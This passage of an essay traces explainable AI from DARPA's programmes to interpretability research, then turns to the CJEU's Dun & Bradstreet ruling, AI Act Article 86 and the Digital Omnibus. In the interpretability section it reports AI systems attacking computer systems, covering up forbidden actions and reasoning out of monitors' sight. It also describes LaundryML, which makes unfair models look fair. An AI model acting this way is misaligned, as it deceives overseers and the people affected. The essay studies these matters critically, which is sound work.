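Of Adadi and Berrada's four reasons for explanation, these two projects served improvement and control, but neither gave users grounds for accepting a particular decision.

### The operator and the refused applicant

DARPA's interest extended beyond military uses. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists medicine, finance and law among the fields that need explainable AI. Gunning's typical user asks "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" In a bank, that user is the loan officer. Turek's longer list of people who need explanations includes developers, service members, policymakers and regulators, but not the person the decision is about.

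An operator who chooses whether to rely on a system needs to know how it will behave across many future cases. A borrower refused a loan has no choice about the bank's model, and needs the reasons for one past decision in a form that lets her dispute it. The main measures in DARPA's programme reflect the operator's needs. The measure closest to the borrower's needs is "correctability", whether users could identify and correct the system's errors, which DARPA listed as "extra credit".

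DARPA's analyst weighs a recommendation before she acts on it, so her decision would normally fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only solely automated decisions. People affected by her decisions could still benefit from DARPA's research, since an analyst who understands the software is more likely to notice its mistakes. But that benefit depends on her diligence and gives them no legal claim.

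### From explanations to interpretability

DARPA returned to the subject under the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control of AI systems and their resistance to attack. By then the main concern was large language models, which produce text and increasingly act as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. According to the plan, as quoted by the defence news site Breaking Defense, technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake.

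DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation and a federal centre for AI standards. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university researchers, sets the goal of "operational interpretability". Many existing methods can indicate only that a feature mattered, and DARPA wants testable claims about which mechanism inside a model caused a decision and how it will behave under stress. For agents, an explanation has to cover a whole sequence of actions. The cause of a failure may lie many steps back, and DARPA also wants methods that can find it without access to the model's internals.

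DARPA also warns that automated explanations may be "fluent but unfaithful" and lead people to trust a system too much. The earlier programme already tested whether people trusted systems appropriately, but a language model can write a persuasive account of its own behaviour even if it is false. DARPA therefore wants continuous checks on the explanations themselves.

AI Forge is too new to show whether any of this is achievable. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the programme's online platform, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. Projects are to last 12 months, and those in the first cycle could cost up to $1.5 million each. For the second cycle, GovSignals lists two interpretability challenges: predicting failures as they emerge and identifying their causes.

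AI companies have also moved towards more immediate goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and turned to problems it could solve directly. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into readable components and working out how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was now concentrating on work likely to improve safety at once or within 6 to 18 months.

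One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers have been monitoring models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before answering, and this written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know why a model acted as it did, and the model's written account may not reveal this.

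The new tools look inside the model instead. One of them, the J-lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It uses Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly, and averages them over many positions in a text. Some positions are so noisy that they distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the model's internal activity into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

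## Courts, lawmakers and the limits of explanations, 2019–2026

The case that settled much of the dispute over the GDPR began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit assessment had rated the customer, known in the court papers as CK, a poor risk. The operator had bought the assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in them.

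### "Equal weighting"

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that because of trade secrets it did not have to tell her more than it already had. According to the Court of Justice of the EU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let CK understand how the company had arrived at the score.

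That ruling became final, but it did CK little good. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, although the company had told her nothing further. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what exactly the company should disclose. The expert listed four items:

- the personal data used for each factor in the score, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
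- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To see how much these items would add, suppose a score is the sum of three values and the operator requires a score of 50.

| Factor | Customer's data | Interval | Value | Value in the next interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 24 | 18–25 | 10 | 22 |
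| Address | Outer district | Outer districts | 12 | 16 |
| Time at address | 1 year | Under 2 years | 20 | 30 |

The customer scores 42. The formula adds the three values, so the company could truthfully tell her that it weights them equally, but she still wouldn't know why the operator refused her. With the expert's four items, she could add up the score herself and see that she would have got the contract if she had been 26 or had lived at her address for two years, but that living in a better district alone would not have been enough.

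The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that the company's account was true, and proposed a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. There was good reason to doubt the account, because the score that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK showed very good credit standing, whereas the profile actually used had rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

### What the Court of Justice required

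The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for the person asking.

The Court first considered the word "meaningful", which corresponds to "useful" in the Dutch version of the GDPR, "relevant" in the Romanian and "significant" in the Spanish. It treated these meanings as complementary. It then found that the provision's main purpose is to let people use their rights to express a view on an automated decision and contest it. It reasoned that those rights would not fully protect someone who could not understand the reasons for the decision. The Court cited Recital 71 in support.

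The judgment is very close to Brkan's 2018 argument that the right to contest would be "an empty shell" without reasons. It goes against Wachter and colleagues on Article 15, always the weakest part of their case, and supplies the link between explaining and contesting that they had found missing from the text. But a person has to request the explanation, and the judgment does not require a lender to send one to every refused applicant.

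The Court also held that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure it actually applied, in a way that shows CK which of her data it used and, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The company must also explain the gap between the good score it reported to her and the bad one behind the refusal. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible, so Dun & Bradstreet could not have met its duty by sending CK the expert's second item. Nor can a company plead that its system is too complicated to explain. A bank that replaces its scorecard with a neural network has the same duty to its applicants as before.

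For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed in 2017 as something organisations might offer beyond their legal duties. Although the sceptics lost the argument about Article 15, this proposal of theirs now looks like the easiest way to comply with it.

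The Court held that a company that considers information a trade secret must hand it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The Court found that the GDPR does not allow this, because the interests have to be weighed case by case. The same procedure applies to other people's data, including the list of scores the expert wanted. It lets an independent body check the company's account without making its model public. How well it works will depend on how closely authorities look; the City of Vienna, for example, had been satisfied with "equal weighting".

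The Court had suspended CK's case until it decided *SCHUFA Holding*, another case about credit scoring, in December 2023. Barczentewicz (2026) writes in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the judgment endorsed the view that Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions in principle, a reading Brkan had also argued for. The Vienna court maintained its questions after *SCHUFA*, which had not answered them. In CK's case the Court then placed the duty to explain on Dun & Bradstreet, although the operator had refused the contract. This makes sense, because a business that buys a score may know nothing about how it was calculated.

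The case also supports Edwards and Veale's doubts about how much an individual right can achieve. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice, which then left the Vienna court to apply the law. Few people would persist that long over a €10 contract, though later applicants can cite the judgment.

### Explanations under the AI Act

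Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. These systems are listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as credit scoring, recruitment, education, public benefits and law enforcement. Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems on that list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

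Such a person can ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (quoted in Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*).

The biggest difference from the GDPR is that Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions a human makes using a model's output. Suppose a loan officer reads a model's risk score, looks through the applicant's payslips and turns her down. If the officer really assessed the case, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, but Article 86 does. This closes much of the gap that Edwards and Veale identified, since they observed that important decisions are rarely fully automated. Article 86 also goes further than the French law they described, which covers only public administration.

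The applicant may get a less informative explanation, however. The bank could say that the officer gave the score considerable weight and was also concerned about the applicant's irregular income. That would describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision without explaining why the score was low. Courts could read "main elements" as including the reasons for the score, but the wording does not clearly require this.

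Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR. It also would not help the injured passenger in Brkan and Bonnet's self-driving car example, because Annex III does not list cars.

The EU has since delayed the rules on high-risk systems through its AI omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Negotiators reached a deal in early May 2026, and member states' representatives confirmed it on 13 May, as Digital Watch reports in *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The EU adopted the package in June. According to Barczentewicz, it moves the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into products to 2 August 2028.

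The effect on Article 86 is less certain. The article gives a right to the affected person and is in the Act's chapter on remedies, separate from the obligations on companies. This supports the view that it has applied since August 2026, when most of the Act took effect. But it covers only systems that count as high-risk, and the omnibus delays the rules on those systems. Even if the right already applies, a deployer may struggle to give a good explanation until the developer has to supply proper documentation. In the meantime, people refused credit can rely more safely on the GDPR, provided that the decision was solely automated.

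### Reopening Article 22

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a second package, usually called the Digital Omnibus, which would rewrite Article 22. The Council of the EU's position on it has shifted. The Council first responded with its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, and followed with a revised compromise, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), on 21 May.

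| Version | Basic rule | Contract exception |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR in force | A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions | The decision must be "necessary" for a contract |
| Commission, November 2025 | Solely automated decisions are allowed, but only in listed cases | "Necessary" even if a human could have decided |
| Council, February 2026 | As in force | As in force |
| Council, May 2026 | The right not to be subject returns | "Necessary"; the point about human decisions appears only in Recital 38 |

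The change to the basic rule matters less than it seems, since the listed cases are still contract, authorisation by law and explicit consent. But the change to the contract exception could matter a great deal, because the Commission's wording would rule out the strict reading of "necessary", under which banks can almost never use the exception.

*Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, warns that companies could then justify automated decisions more easily, and recommends leaving Article 22 unchanged. Barczentewicz, by contrast, calls the clarification the Commission's most useful change to the article and regrets that the Council has left it to a recital.

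EDRi is probably right that more decisions would be automated, but the Commission's change might also give more people a right to an explanation. A bank that cannot use the exception has to involve a human, and once that human genuinely assesses the case, the applicant has no claim under the GDPR to an explanation of an automated decision. If the bank can lawfully automate the refusal, it must explain the result and offer human intervention on request. The change might therefore also mean that more refusals go unreviewed unless the applicant asks for human intervention.

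The Council's compromise in May repeats what legislators did with the right to explanation, which they moved from the articles of the GDPR to Recital 71. The Court used that recital to help establish the right nine years after the GDPR was adopted. If Recital 38 survives, banks may one day cite it in a similar way.

The Court based the right to explanation on Article 15. A less prominent amendment proposed by the Commission could affect explanations more directly, because it would let organisations refuse a request under that article, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the article "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A borrower who is refused a loan usually wants an explanation to help her get the loan or win a dispute. A bank could argue that this is such a purpose, although the Court treats contesting a decision as the main reason for the right.

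Both Council texts narrow the ground for refusal to cases where the organisation can demonstrate an "abusive intention". EDRi would prefer to drop the amendment. If it stays, EDRi wants the law to state that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad, exploratory or meant to check whether the processing was lawful. That addition would protect people like CK, who cannot make a precise request about a system they know nothing about.

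The package would also relax the Article 13 duty to inform people when collecting their data, for instance for a craftsman dealing with clients. The Commission's text and both Council texts exclude lenders that take solely automated decisions from this exemption.

None of this is law yet. EU leaders had called for agreement on all pending omnibus packages before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of June 2026. The Council settled its position only on 21 October, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It will next negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission in a trilogue, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

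The Parliament has had trouble agreeing on its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's talks paused after a split within the European People's Party, the largest group. On 19 November, a year after the proposal, a broad coalition including LDH, the French human rights league, urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification. LDH published the appeal as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). For now, Article 22 applies as the EU adopted it in 2016.

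### Can explanations do what the law asks?

The Court assumed that a company can explain an automated decision well enough for a person to contest it. Douglas, a biomedical ethicist at Monash University, doubts this for complex models. Methods such as LIME only approximate how a model reaches its decisions, and he argues that the approximation worsens as models become more complex. An inaccurate explanation may be useless to its recipient or may persuade her to accept an unfair decision. He concludes that the right to explanation is feasible only for models people can understand, and that the law should allow only those models to be used for fully automated decisions.

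This is a serious objection to LIME, but it does not apply to every post-hoc explanation. A bank can test a counterfactual by changing the applicant's file and running the model again. If the loan is now approved, the counterfactual is true of that model, however complex the model is. The kind of explanation the Court suggested can therefore be fully accurate.

Its weakness is that the company chooses which variation to report. In the invented example, the company could tell the customer that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for two years, or if she had been 26. Both statements are true, but the second would alert her to possible age discrimination, so a company worried about complaints has good reason to send the first.

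Bordt, Finck and colleagues argued in a 2022 paper, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for the law's purposes, which other mechanisms could often serve better. They call a context adversarial when the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests, as a lender and a refused applicant usually do. Different methods can explain the same decision differently, and often there is no agreed way to tell which explanation is right, so the lender can pick whichever suits it.

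In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues presented LaundryML, a program that a company could use to produce explanations that make an unfair model look fair. It searches through many short lists of if-then rules for one that closely imitates the black-box model's decisions but treats groups more equally than the model does. On real data about income and reoffending, it found rule lists that matched the models well and looked considerably fairer.

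Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A rule list that approves 50 of each could disagree with the model on only 10 men and 10 women, matching it in 180 of 200 cases. The lender could then present the list as a 90% accurate account of its model, even though the list hides the 20-point gap in approval rates between men and women.

LaundryML shows what a dishonest company could do, but it is not evidence that companies do it. A refused applicant sees only one explanation of one decision, so she cannot tell whether the company is being honest. An authority or court with access to the model could find out by running it on many applicants' files and comparing the results for different groups. The Court's procedure for trade secrets could provide some of that access, but only after someone has asked for an explanation and the company has claimed secrecy.

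Douglas's proposal to allow only readable models would make such deception harder, but it would not have been enough for CK. The expert believed that a formula, a set of values and their intervals would account for her score, so the model was probably readable to anyone who had them. But Dun & Bradstreet did not want to disclose them.

Douglas would go further and stop automating decisions that depend on predicting what people will do, including whether they will repay a loan. In his view, such predictions are unreliable and deny people their capacity to act otherwise. He would rather have software support human decision-makers, for example by showing them how they and their colleagues decided similar cases, which could make their decisions more consistent. But a loan officer still has to predict whether the applicant will repay, and she may be no better than the software at giving the true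 reasons for a refusal.
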